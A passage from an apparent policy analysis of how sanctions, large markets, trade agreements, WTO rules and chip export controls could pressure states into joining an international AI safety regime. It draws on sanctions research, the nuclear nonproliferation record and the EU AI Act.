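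Counting only the sanctions that are imposed can badly understate how often sanctions change policy. Imagine that a sender threatens 100 governments and always carries out its threats. Fifty yield at once, and it sanctions the other 50. Ten of those had thought it was bluffing and soon give way, while 40 hold out. Another 40 governments had been considering the same policy but dropped it before anyone threatened them, because they expected to be sanctioned.

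| What a researcher counts | Cases | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed sanctions only | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Threats as well | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Policies dropped in advance as well | 140 | 100 | 71% |

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, looked for this pattern in 195 American disputes over trade, labour standards and the environment, where set procedures make threats public. Targets made significant concessions in 67% of the disputes that ended at the threat stage and in 42% of those in which the United States imposed sanctions. The gap is smaller in Morgan and colleagues' data. Threats alone succeeded in 46% of cases and imposed sanctions in 37%, if negotiated settlements count as successes and unknown outcomes as failures.

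Governments often make threats over security issues in private, so there is less evidence about them. Drezner found 39 cases in the 1990s in which Russia used or threatened economic pressure, while a standard list of imposed sanctions had only five. The success rate was 59% on his list and 40% on the standard one.

These results don't mean a threat has a two-in-three chance of moving a determined holdout, because the governments that gave in early often had little at stake. Senders may also avoid threats they expect to fail, which would make threats look more effective than they are. An AI regime's early penalties could still achieve more than its sanctions record would later suggest, because the countries that were easiest to win over would never have become targets.

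### Why rivals concede less

If two governments each knew what the other would do, and could compromise, the one considering sanctions would never need to impose them. It would either see that a threat was pointless or get what it wanted by making one. Drezner attributes the sanctions that are imposed to what the two governments expect from each other in the future.

When two states expect further conflict with each other, the target of sanctions worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next dispute and invite new demands. The sender has the same worry about backing down, so it is more willing to accept the losses that sanctions cause it. Drezner's model predicts a long deadlock in these cases if the two sides also cannot divide what is being demanded. Between friendly states, the target has less to fear from conceding, but the sender is more reluctant to damage a useful relationship.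 Governments therefore tend to impose sanctions most readily on the states least likely to concede.

Hufbauer and colleagues' figures fit this account. Sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases where the two governments had previously been on cordial terms, 33% where relations were neutral and 19% where they were hostile. In seven of the nine successes against hostile targets, the sender also used or threatened force. The evidence for this pattern is stronger than the evidence for the explanation, because some later tests have found little support for bargaining models of this kind once sanctions have been imposed.

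The United States and China expect more conflict with each other, which makes either a poor target for the other's sanctions. Sanctions could still work better if the demand leaves room for compromise. Governments can bargain over the size of training runs or the number of inspections and settle on something in between. They have much less room to do so if the demand is that China permanently give up trying to catch up.

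### What else makes a target give way

Sanctions succeed more often when the demand is modest. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, they succeeded in 51% of cases when the goal was a modest change, such as the release of a political prisoner, and in about 30% when the goal was regime change, a weaker military or another major shift in policy. Requiring companies to report AI accidents is a more modest demand than halting frontier development.

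Costlier sanctions also seem to work better. The average loss to the target was 3.3% of national output in successful cases and 1.6% in failures, excluding the extreme case of Iraq after 1990. Pape found no significant link between cost and success, but with only five successes he had little chance of detecting one. Across many different statistical models of the threat data, severe costs to the target were linked to success at every stage. However, high costs do not guarantee success. Pape estimated that Iraq lost 48% of its national output for more than five years, and its government still did not give way.

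Studies appear to disagree on whether large coalitions make sanctions more likely to succeed. Morgan and colleagues found that 51% of multilateral efforts with known outcomes succeeded, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. Hufbauer and colleagues found no overall difference in international cooperation between successes and failures. The disagreement may arise partly because senders look for allies when the goal is hard, so coalitions take on more difficult cases. Among attempts to weaken a military or force another major change, the successful ones had more cooperation. The involvement of an international institution was also associated with success across the statistical models of the threat data, perhaps because institutions make it harder for members to drop out.

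An AI regime would probably need a coalition, since no member could isolate a large economy alone. But coalition members often enforce the same policy differently. Yalcin and colleagues estimated that American and Canadian sanctions on Russia after 2022 were the strictest and British and Japanese sanctions the most lenient. The Italian institute IAI reports that coordination between the United States and Europe has become much rarer under the second Trump administration.

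Countries outside the coalition can also offset much of the effect of sanctions. In Hufbauer and colleagues' cases, another government helped the target in 23% of failures but only 11% of successes. After the 2022 sanctions, for example, Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey grew by more than the usual diversion of trade would explain. Yalcin and colleagues estimated that Russia's trade with the countries that sanctioned it fell by only about 24% relative to its trade with other countries. By comparison, a Bundesbank discussion paper by Kwon, Nagengast and colleagues (2026) found that sanctions cut trade between sender and target by more than half on average. Yalcin and colleagues suggest that cheaper trade with India, China and Turkey might even have left Russia better off overall, but they did not show that it had.

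Democracies appear to yield to sanctions more often than autocracies. Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded in 47% of cases against democracies, 28% against autocracies and 34% against governments in between. An autocrat can push the losses onto people with no political power, as Rhodesia's white government did when black incomes fell and white living standards rose. But the link between type of government and success was weaker once they controlled for other factors, and it may partly reflect whether the target was friendly with the country imposing the sanctions.

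Nearly all this evidence comes from large economies sanctioning much smaller ones. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the typical sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. An AI regime pressing China or the United States would have nothing like that advantage. Russia is the closest recent case, and after almost three years of the broadest sanctions any major economy had faced, it was still fighting in Ukraine.

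### The nuclear record

Governments have used sanctions for decades to stop other states from building nuclear weapons. Like frontier AI, these weapons could give a state a security advantage that ordinary trade cannot replace.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions against nuclear proliferation had worked better than their public failures suggested. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws requiring the United States to cut aid to countries that acquired certain nuclear technology. Miller found that sanctions since then had rarely stopped a weapons programme already under way, but that the threat of them had deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. The governments that went ahead were mostly isolated, with little American trade, aid or protection to lose, so the sanctions Washington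 imposed usually failed.

The deterrent effect of sanctions is hard to isolate because a state that depends on the United States for its defence has more to lose from sanctions but also less need for its own nuclear weapons. The two factors were closely connected in South Korea and Taiwan.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began looking into nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops from the country. His government planned to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States and Canada threatened to withhold support for South Korea's civilian reactors, and American officials warned that the wider security relationship was at risk. Park's government cancelled the plant in early 1976, before anyone had imposed sanctions. Pape counted this among his five successes, although he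 thought the reasons for the decision were unclear. Park may have been at least as worried about losing American protection as about losing the reactors.

Taiwan was also under American protection, but it complied less fully. In 1976 it promised Washington that it would not reprocess nuclear fuel, then carried on, so Pape counts the episode as a failure. The weapons work ended only after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been passing information to the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988. Washington used the evidence to make Taiwan close a research reactor and stop the programme. The United States had about as much leverage in 1976 as in 1988, but by 1988 it knew what Taiwan was hiding.

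Pakistan had a stronger motive to build nuclear weapons, and the United States put less consistent pressure on it. Pakistan started its programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and became more determined when India tested a nuclear device two years later. The United States cut off aid in 1979. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and by 1981 it had agreed a new aid package of about $3.2 billion. It cut aid again in 1990, after Soviet troops had left, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, two weeks after India did. Hufbauer and colleagues describe the international response as indecisive, and in 1999 Congress let the president waive many of the sanctions, which would otherwise have blocked American farm exports and other business.

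North Korea accepted limits when it received something in return. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the country tested its first bomb in 2006. Felbermayr and colleagues list it among the few countries that essentially every other state sanctions. Its leaders still kept the weapons, while China provided most of the country's foreign trade.

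Iran went furthest in accepting limits under pressure. In 2007 Hufbauer and colleagues noted that the United States had little economic leverage over Iran because its embargo had already cut off almost all trade between the two countries. The strongest pressure came a few years later, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States passed a law to penalize foreign banks that handled the payments. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. In 2015 it agreed to give up most of its enriched uranium and admit more inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. It kept the right to enrich uranium to a low level, which the United States had earlier refused to accept.

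The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the following year. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. In late August Britain, France and Germany started a 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions, which came back into force in late September. Shortly before the UN sanctions returned, Rob Macaire argued in a piece for the Atlantic Council that it was the best time to negotiate with Iran and that restoring the sanctions could lead to further confrontation.

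Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in a deal to end its isolation, and eight years later NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. North Korean officials said at the time that Libya had been tricked into disarming. In Drezner's model, governments have this same fear that a concession will leave them weaker in the next conflict.

### From nuclear weapons to AI

The nuclear record gives little reason to think that sanctions alone would make a state abandon a technology it saw as vital to its security. South Korea and Taiwan could give up their nuclear weapons programs because the United States was already protecting them. Iran and North Korea accepted partial limits for a time, in return for benefits that later disappeared. To get more than temporary, partial limits from a leading AI state, a safety regime would have to reduce the danger that made the state want the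 technology. No outside power could protect China or the United States as the United States protected South Korea, so the best substitute would be proof to each that the other was stopping too.

Unlike a bomb, AI also earns money, so a government that gave up frontier AI would lose business and tax revenue as well as military power. Many companies would lobby against the deal. But a state can limit AI without giving it up entirely. It could keep selling existing models while agreeing not to train larger ones, much as Iran kept its power reactor while limiting enrichment. Such a deal would leave the state with more to lose if it cheated.

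Members would find it harder to decide when to carry out a threat over AI than over nuclear weapons. A nuclear test is unmistakable, so American law could tie sanctions to it. But a company might improve a model through many small changes, with no obvious moment at which it became too dangerous. Members with a lot of trade at stake could always say that the evidence was not yet strong enough, and a holdout that expected this would take the threat less seriously.

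Miller's finding suggests threatening sanctions before a state has a large programme to defend. The United States and China already have such programmes, but many other countries that could afford frontier data centres have not yet built them. These countries often depend on American chips and cloud companies, and some also depend on American protection. If the United States joined the regime, its threat could deter several of them without anyone imposing sanctions. If it stayed out, their dependence on it would discourage them from joining.

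Temporary limits may also be more useful for AI than they were for nuclear weapons. North Korea's plutonium freeze lasted eight years, and most people remember it as a failure because the country later built the bomb. An eight-year freeze on frontier AI would be three years longer than the pause proposed in Plan A. It would be valuable if researchers used the time to make the next models safer and inspectors could verify the freeze.

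## Can trade agreements and large markets spread AI rules?

Sanctions cut trade with a state that refuses a demand. A state or bloc with a large market can also change how foreigners behave by setting conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. The European Union has done this with chemicals, food and personal data, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford named this influence the Brussels effect.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *How EU regulation will impact the global AI market*, describe two ways EU rules can spread abroad. Companies may change the products they sell outside Europe too, as Apple did when it moved iPhones everywhere to the charging port that EU law required. Or foreign governments may copy the law, as Brazil did in 2018 with a data protection act modelled on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Writing while the EU AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and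 Anderljung tentatively expected both effects for parts of it.

If companies adopt a safety regime's rules on their own, the regime gets some compliance even if their government hasn't signed. A government that copies the rules into its own law has already done much of what membership would require, so it should find it easier to join.

### When companies adopt one standard everywhere

According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, a rule spreads through companies when they can't easily leave the market that made it and when selling a separate version there would cost more than using the stricter version everywhere.

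AI developers meet the first condition only partly. Few would give up European customers permanently, but they can delay releases there, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld some of its Llama models from the EU. They can also keep a model off the market altogether. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is located. A developer that used its most dangerous model only inside its American offices might therefore never come under these rules.

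Researchers disagree about the second condition, and Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) summarise both positions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Some argue that companies can easily limit their compliance with AI rules to the markets that require it. A company can sell the same trained model everywhere but give the full risk assessments only to its European customers, and the extra paperwork costs little compared with building the model. Others argue that the EU's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that companies won't want to build a different model for each market.

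Whether trade agreements and large markets can spread an AI rule probably depends on the rule. A company can easily tell users in Europe that they are talking to a machine and switch that notice off elsewhere. But if it tests a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks and then fixes what it finds, everyone who uses that model benefits, which is encouraging for a regime based on testing.

### What the AI Act required by December 2026

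The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, changed the timetable. The dates below come from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the European Commission's *AI Act* page and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on eight practices, including social scoring | In effect since February 2025 |
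| Ban on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | In effect since December 2026 |
| Duties on providers of general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026, but models sold before August 2025 have until August 2027 |
| Labels for chatbots and deepfakes | In effect since August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
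| High-risk AI built into regulated products | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The EU therefore delayed its main rules on how people use AI but kept to its date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most for safety. Providers of the most advanced models must address risks that include cyberattacks and loss of human control. The EU's AI Office is starting enforcement with a small team of 36 people. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

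Enforcement of the EU AI Act has at least started. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), a lawyer who represents model providers reports that the office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable and dangerous ones, had to answer extra questions.

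### Which foreign developers signed up

Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to a safety regime.

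Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). TechInformed noted that the first list of signatories contained no Chinese companies. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were still not on it a year later. The Act still binds all these companies if they sell models in Europe, but the EU would have trouble collecting a fine from a company that had no European office and gave its models away.

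Companies that sign the EU's AI code of practice get a modest reward. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Most of the leading American developers accepted the European safety commitments despite their government's objections. A safety regime might get similar commitments from companies with many customers in its member countries.

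The code may have changed less than the list suggests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published plans for testing dangerous models before the EU drafted it, and the drafters borrowed from those plans. The code's main contribution may be to let a regulator check whether companies do what they had already promised.

The evidence for companies in general is weaker. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reported a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and only 53% of those frameworks mentioned the Act. Of the companies that cited the Act in their public disclosures, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU. That is about 100 non-EU companies, or 3% of the sample.

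Many of these 100 probably sell in Europe, so they are obeying a law that applies to them. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns against confusing a law's reach abroad with other kinds of influence. The Brussels effect begins when a Californian company that must follow the Act in Paris also follows it in Chicago, where it doesn't have to.

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that language-model companies still used the GDPR's terms in their privacy policies, but only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is a weak test of the AI Act's influence, because a company wouldn't normally describe its safety testing in a privacy policy, and the EU couldn't yet enforce the Act's rules for AI models.

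### Few governments have copied the rules on models

Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in the EU and 19 other places with no frontier developer, including Japan, India, Britain, Brazil and Kenya. Most addressed risk assessment, testing, prohibited uses or incident reports, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea had binding, economy-wide rules requiring model providers to assess their risks. No other government in the sample had adopted the EU's category of general-purpose models by name.

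Other governments did borrow the idea of stricter rules for high-risk uses, though the EU has since postponed its own. Kenya, Chile, Brazil and Nigeria have drafted bills with compulsory risk assessments for AI providers, but none had passed by July 2026. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* names Peru as the clearest imitator, with two AI laws that echo Europe's. Yet Schwab and colleagues found no definition of general-purpose AI, or anything like it, in Peru's rules.

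Other governments have made their own AI rules. Arab News' *Brave new world* (2026) reported that Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. Japan has passed a law that promotes AI and contains no penalties. California, home to most of the leading American developers, has a law on frontier models that defines the dangers differently from the EU. Dawn (2026) roughly divides the frameworks other countries are adopting into risk-based rules like Europe's and looser guidelines that favour innovation.

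ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) argues that poorer countries should not copy EU-style rules, because these would slow the spread of AI there, hold back local companies and entrench Western competitors. This is a reasonable objection to burdensome rules on everyday uses, but it applies much less to rules for the few companies that build frontier models, since hardly any of them are in poorer countries. For the same reason, these countries' governments gain little by passing such rules alone.

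The GDPR spread more widely than the AI Act partly because it gave governments a reason to pass similar laws. The EU lets personal data flow freely to a country whose privacy law it judges adequate, so a government could help all its exporters by improving its law. Japan and South Korea each strengthened their data protection before the EU judged it adequate. The AI Act gives a country no comparable reward. A Kenyan company that sells AI in the EU must meet the same requirements whether or not Kenya has a similar law.

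### The carbon border charge

The EU's carbon border charge does reward governments for having their own rules. It applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, companies had to report the emissions from making these goods, and since January 2026 the imports have incurred a charge based on the EU's carbon price. The charge starts small and rises to its full level in 2034, as the EU phases out free emission permits for its own producers.

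Importers can subtract any carbon price the producer has already paid at home. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide costs €80 in the EU and €30 in the exporter's country. Once the charge is fully in effect, the importer owes the €50 difference. If the exporter's government raises its price to €80, the total on European sales stays the same, but that government keeps the extra €50. However, its companies must then also pay the higher price on goods they make for other customers. A country that sells a lot of steel to Europe therefore has a much better reason to act than one that sells little.

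The countries that have responded most clearly do trade heavily with the EU:

- Turkey sends roughly 40% of its goods exports to the EU. In July 2025 it passed a climate law that set up a national carbon market, which the government presented partly as a response to the charge.
- Serbia introduced a small carbon tax in 2026, partly for the same reason.
- Britain already had a carbon market. In May 2025 it agreed with the EU to work towards linking the two markets, so that each side could exempt the other from its border charge.

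The effect on larger countries is harder to judge. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and the EU charge covers all three. But Chinese officials had already planned to add these industries when the EU proposed the charge. India strongly opposes the EU charge but is building a carbon market, and its trade minister has suggested taxing carbon at home so that the money stays in India.

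India, China, Brazil and South Africa have all criticised the charge as unfair to developing countries, and Russia filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2025. India didn't win an exemption in the trade agreement it concluded with the EU in January 2026, but the EU promised to give India any easier terms it gave another country. Promises like this make special deals harder to justify, because the EU has to extend a concession made to one holdout to other countries as well.

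In *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem*, Mavroidis and Tarr accept that the charge protects European producers against dirtier imports, but think it is too weak to make other countries cut emissions. They also cite Bhutan, which has net-zero emissions but no carbon price. Penalizing Bhutan for not having one would cause resentment there without helping the climate.

An AI regime could copy the credit but not the exact charge, because safety tests don't raise money that a government could keep. If members accepted the results of a foreign regulator whose tests were as strict as their own, that country's developers would need only one round of testing. Their government would then have a reason to set up a competent regulator and keep it working. That incentive would be stronger where tests were slow or expensive, and weak for a country whose companies sold no AI abroad.

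### Conditions in trade agreements

Governments have also written conditions on human rights and labour into trade agreements. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton studied how such agreements affected repression, such as torture and political imprisonment, in 177 countries from 1972 to 2002. Agreements that tied trade benefits to human rights standards were followed by somewhat less repression, while those that only mentioned human rights, without putting benefits at risk, had little effect.

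However, countries that accept strict conditions may already be planning to improve. Gabriele Spilker and Tobias Böhmelt tried to account for this in a 2013 study and found that the apparent benefit of strict agreements largely disappeared. A trade agreement with AI conditions could likewise attract mainly governments that have already decided to regulate AI.

Part of the effect may come before an agreement is in force. In *Ex Ante Due Diligence* (2012), Moonhawk Kim found that countries hoping for a trade agreement with the United States strengthened their labour protections before signing it. After signature, the US Congress still has to approve the deal, which gives it a second chance to demand changes.

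Colombia signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2006, but many members of Congress refused to approve it while Colombian trade unionists were being murdered. In April 2011 Colombia promised to create a separate labour ministry, hire inspectors and prosecute more of the killers. Congress approved the agreement that October. Colombia set up the ministry and hired inspectors, but in 2017 the American labour department was still criticising its enforcement.

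A case against Guatemala shows how hard it can be to enforce a trade agreement. In 2008, unions complained that the country wasn't enforcing its labour laws, which its agreement with the United States required it to do. An arbitration panel rejected the American case in 2017. It found that Guatemala had failed to enforce its laws at some workplaces, but that the United States hadn't proved a sustained pattern that affected trade. The process took nine years, long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models.

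The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a faster procedure, which lets the United States act against a single Mexican factory that denies workers their union rights and eventually block its goods. In the first case, in 2021, workers at a General Motors plant in Silao got a new vote on their contract within months and later chose an independent union. An AI agreement could similarly let members suspend one developer or data centre, which would be quicker and less costly than punishing a whole country.

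#### Cambodia's textile quotas

The United States used a continuous reward in its 1999 textile agreement with Cambodia. At the time, rich countries limited how much clothing they imported from each developing country. Cambodia's quota would grow by 6% a year anyway, and the United States could add as much as another 14% if the country's factories substantially complied with labour law. A later extension raised the maximum bonus to 18%.

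The United States at first withheld the bonus because it judged compliance inadequate, then offered part of it if Cambodia would let the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, inspect the factories. Cambodia agreed. The bonus went to the country as a whole, so one bad factory could make the others lose business, and the government let factories export under the quota only if they accepted inspection. Working conditions improved, and the industry grew quickly.

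The quotas ended worldwide in 2005, but inspections continued because foreign clothing brands wanted them. A 2012 study by Debra Ang, Drusilla Brown and colleagues found that compliance improved more slowly after the ILO stopped publishing the names of factories that broke the rules. Compliance didn't collapse, so some of the gains lasted without the quota bonus.

Cambodia was small, poor and dependent on American buyers, and decent working conditions didn't threaten its government's survival. Trade pressure failed when the EU demanded political freedoms that did threaten it. In 2020 the EU withdrew some of Cambodia's tariff benefits after the government had banned the main opposition party and jailed critics. The cut affected about a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU, but the government didn't lift the ban.

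An AI regime could use the Cambodian method with states that want more computing power than they can buy. Each year, inspectors would check how a state supervised its data centres, and a good report would increase the computing power it could import the following year. Annual checks suit AI better than a single reform before signature, because the rules will have to change as models improve. But a state that started cheating would lose only future increases, so members would need another penalty for serious violations.

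#### Trade benefits for joining treaties

Under a scheme called GSP+, the EU already gives lower tariffs to some poorer countries that ratify and carry out 27 international conventions on human rights, labour, the environment and good governance. El Salvador ratified two ILO conventions on trade unions in 2006 to keep these benefits. Its Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that part of one was unconstitutional, the EU opened an investigation in 2008, and El Salvador amended its constitution in 2009. The EU could add an AI safety treaty to the list.

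This is the closest existing precedent for using trade to make states join, but rich countries and large emerging economies such as China don't qualify. The beneficiaries also vary in how well they follow the conventions, and the EU rarely withdraws their tariff cuts. Sri Lanka lost its benefits in 2010 because of its human rights record and regained them in 2017, after voters replaced the government.

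### What current trade agreements say about AI

Most AI clauses in trade agreements require little. In the 2020 Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, for example, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore agreed to try to promote ethical AI frameworks and recognised the value of common principles, but no member loses any trade if its AI companies behave badly.

Some trade agreements could hinder safety rules. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from demanding the source code of software from another member country, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of allowing its sale. Companies wanted this rule to stop governments from passing company secrets to competitors. A regulator may still demand the code for a specific investigation or inspection if it keeps the code confidential.

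It isn't clear whether that exception would cover routine checks of every new model. Many safety tests don't need the exception, since a tester can give a model dangerous tasks without reading its code. But an inspector might have to read the code to find out how a company trained a model, or whether it hid a forbidden training run. It is also unclear whether a model's weights count as source code, because the negotiators were thinking of ordinary software. Governments that want a strict regime should add an explicit exception for AI safety checks to new agreements.

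The United States has itself become less committed to these bans. In October 2023 it stopped supporting one such ban in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, saying it needed room to regulate large technology companies. Many of the negotiating governments published a text in 2024 that left the ban out.

### What trade law would allow

WTO rules cover nearly all world trade, including trade between most of the states that matter for AI. Their basic principle is non-discrimination. A government may not treat one WTO member's goods worse than another's, or treat imports worse than similar domestic products. It also generally may not ban imports or exports. A trade ban on countries outside an AI regime would break these rules unless an exception applied.

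Trager and colleagues expect trade restrictions based on internationally agreed AI standards to be legal under the main treaty on trade in goods if they actually reduce the danger. The treaty allows measures that are necessary to protect human life or health, as long as governments don't use them for arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism.

#### The shrimp dispute

The most useful precedent is a WTO dispute over a US ban on shrimp from countries that didn't require fishing boats to protect sea turtles from drowning in their nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought the complaint. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a legitimate conservation purpose, but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly. The United States had demanded practically the same programme that it used at home, even where another method might work as well. It had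 also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four complainants, which were given less time to adapt.

The United States kept the ban but began to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and it tried to negotiate with the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001. A government can therefore make imports depend on another country's policies if it is flexible and treats countries in the same position alike.

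This favours rules about conduct over rules about membership. If a non-member already tests models as strictly as the regime requires, blocking its companies would punish it for not signing without improving safety. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by exempting non-members that obeyed its limits from its trade restrictions. An AI regime that did the same would be easier to defend legally, but it would give states less reason to sign.

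#### Testing an import ban

Trager and colleagues list four things a WTO panel would weigh in deciding whether a ban was necessary: the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. They are confident only about the importance of the aim. They say that the ban's contribution to its aim and the availability of a less restrictive alternative would depend on how governments designed the ban.

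Their own proposal to block goods with uncertified AI anywhere in the supply chain would probably fail on both. A car doesn't become dangerous when an untested model helps design its door handles, and blocking the car would do little to stop anyone building a dangerous model. Members could instead test the AI products that companies want to sell in their markets. A ban on only untested frontier models would have a much better chance, because it would target the source of the danger.

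Trager and colleagues point out that international standards could help members defend their rules. But the standards would have to come from a body open to all WTO members. In 2012 the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection agreement as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. Standards written by a closed group of allies would have the same weakness.

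Mavroidis and Tarr's climate club is a harder test of the same law. Its members would put high tariffs on carbon-intensive goods from non-members and a further tariff of up to 10% on almost everything else. Nordhaus proposed amending WTO rules to allow his club, but Mavroidis and Tarr think existing law already allows theirs. They note that the two WTO amendments so far took about 20 years to become law. They rely mainly on the exception for conserving natural resources, and cite a recent ruling on Indonesian palm oil that extended it to measures against greenhouse gases.

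The tariff on everything else is the weak point. Mavroidis and Tarr acknowledge that discrimination must be reasonably connected to the policy's aim. They would argue that a general tariff persuades countries to cut emissions, but a panel might see only a tax on unrelated goods such as shirts and furniture. They expect to win, but acknowledge that the law is unsettled.

An AI regime would have an even weaker case. It couldn't use the conservation exception, which requires only that a measure relate to conservation, so it would have to meet a stricter test by showing that its measures are necessary to protect life or health. No panel has ruled on AI safety restrictions, so the following assessments are estimates.

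| Measure | Main legal difficulty | Chance of surviving a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| The same safety tests for all frontier models, foreign and domestic | Showing that the tests are useful | Good |
| A ban on AI from uncertified countries, except models that pass equivalent tests | Applying the exception fairly | Moderate |
| A ban on all AI from non-members | It also blocks safe models | Low |
| A ban on goods made with non-members' AI | Most of the goods pose no AI danger | Very low |
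| A general tariff on non-members | Almost no connection to AI | Very low |

#### Services

Much of the trade in AI would come under a separate treaty on services, because customers usually use models over the internet. Trager and colleagues concede that lawyers debate whether existing trade law applies to AI, but earlier rulings have applied that law to other new technologies.

The services treaty also forbids discrimination between WTO members. However, unless a government has promised to open a sector to foreign companies and treat them like its own, it doesn't have to do so. Many governments made broad promises on computer services in the 1990s, long before anyone sold access to language models. They may already have promised to let in foreign AI.

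The United States had a similar surprise over online gambling. Antigua complained that American laws kept out its betting websites, and in 2005 the Appellate Body found that the United States had unintentionally promised to open this market. It accepted that the laws protected public morals, but the United States still lost because it hadn't shown that it applied them equally to American companies taking bets on horse races. Members of an AI regime would also have to hold their own developers to every rule they enforced against outsiders.

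#### The security exception

WTO members may also take action they consider necessary for their essential security interests. Trager and colleagues cite this exception as another possible defence. The United States has long argued that each government can decide for itself when the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed.

In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that it could check whether a state claiming a security exception faced a war or "other emergency in international relations", as the treaty requires in most such cases. It found an emergency between Russia and Ukraine, so Russia could restrict Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because the tensions Washington described weren't serious enough.

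Concern about what AI might do in a few years would probably not qualify as an emergency, but a government's refusal to stop a project that had already caused a major attack might. The exception also covers goods supplied to a foreign military, so it could protect some limits on chip exports. It also allows governments to carry out their duties under the UN Charter, so a Security Council resolution ordering restrictions would settle most of the legal doubts. However, the United States and China could each veto a resolution aimed at itself.

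#### Rules without a working appeals court

The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, as the United States did with the steel and aluminium rulings.

The EU, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. The United States and India haven't joined. China could therefore get a final ruling against an EU ban on Chinese AI services. A US case against a similar ban on American services could end without a binding result unless both sides agreed to another form of appeal.

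Even a WTO member that loses a final ruling doesn't have to compensate others for trade it has already blocked. It has to change its rules or offer compensation for the trade it continues to block, and if it does neither, the winner may restrict trade in return. Cases often last several years, so a coalition that wanted to pressure a holdout for only three or four years could apply most of that pressure before the WTO told it to stop.

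## What has control of AI chips and models won so far?

The United States has used trade pressure on AI since October 2022, when it first restricted sales of advanced chips to China. It has since offered chips to some countries and refused them to others, and in June 2026 it briefly cut foreigners off from two AI models. It did none of this to bring a state into a safety regime, but the record shows how much such controls can deny a country and what countries will promise to buy chips.

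### Why chips are the strongest lever

Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Almost all such chips made outside China depend on the same few companies.

| Step | Main companies | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, then Google, AMD and Amazon | United States |
| Manufacturing it | TSMC | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds the chip data | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
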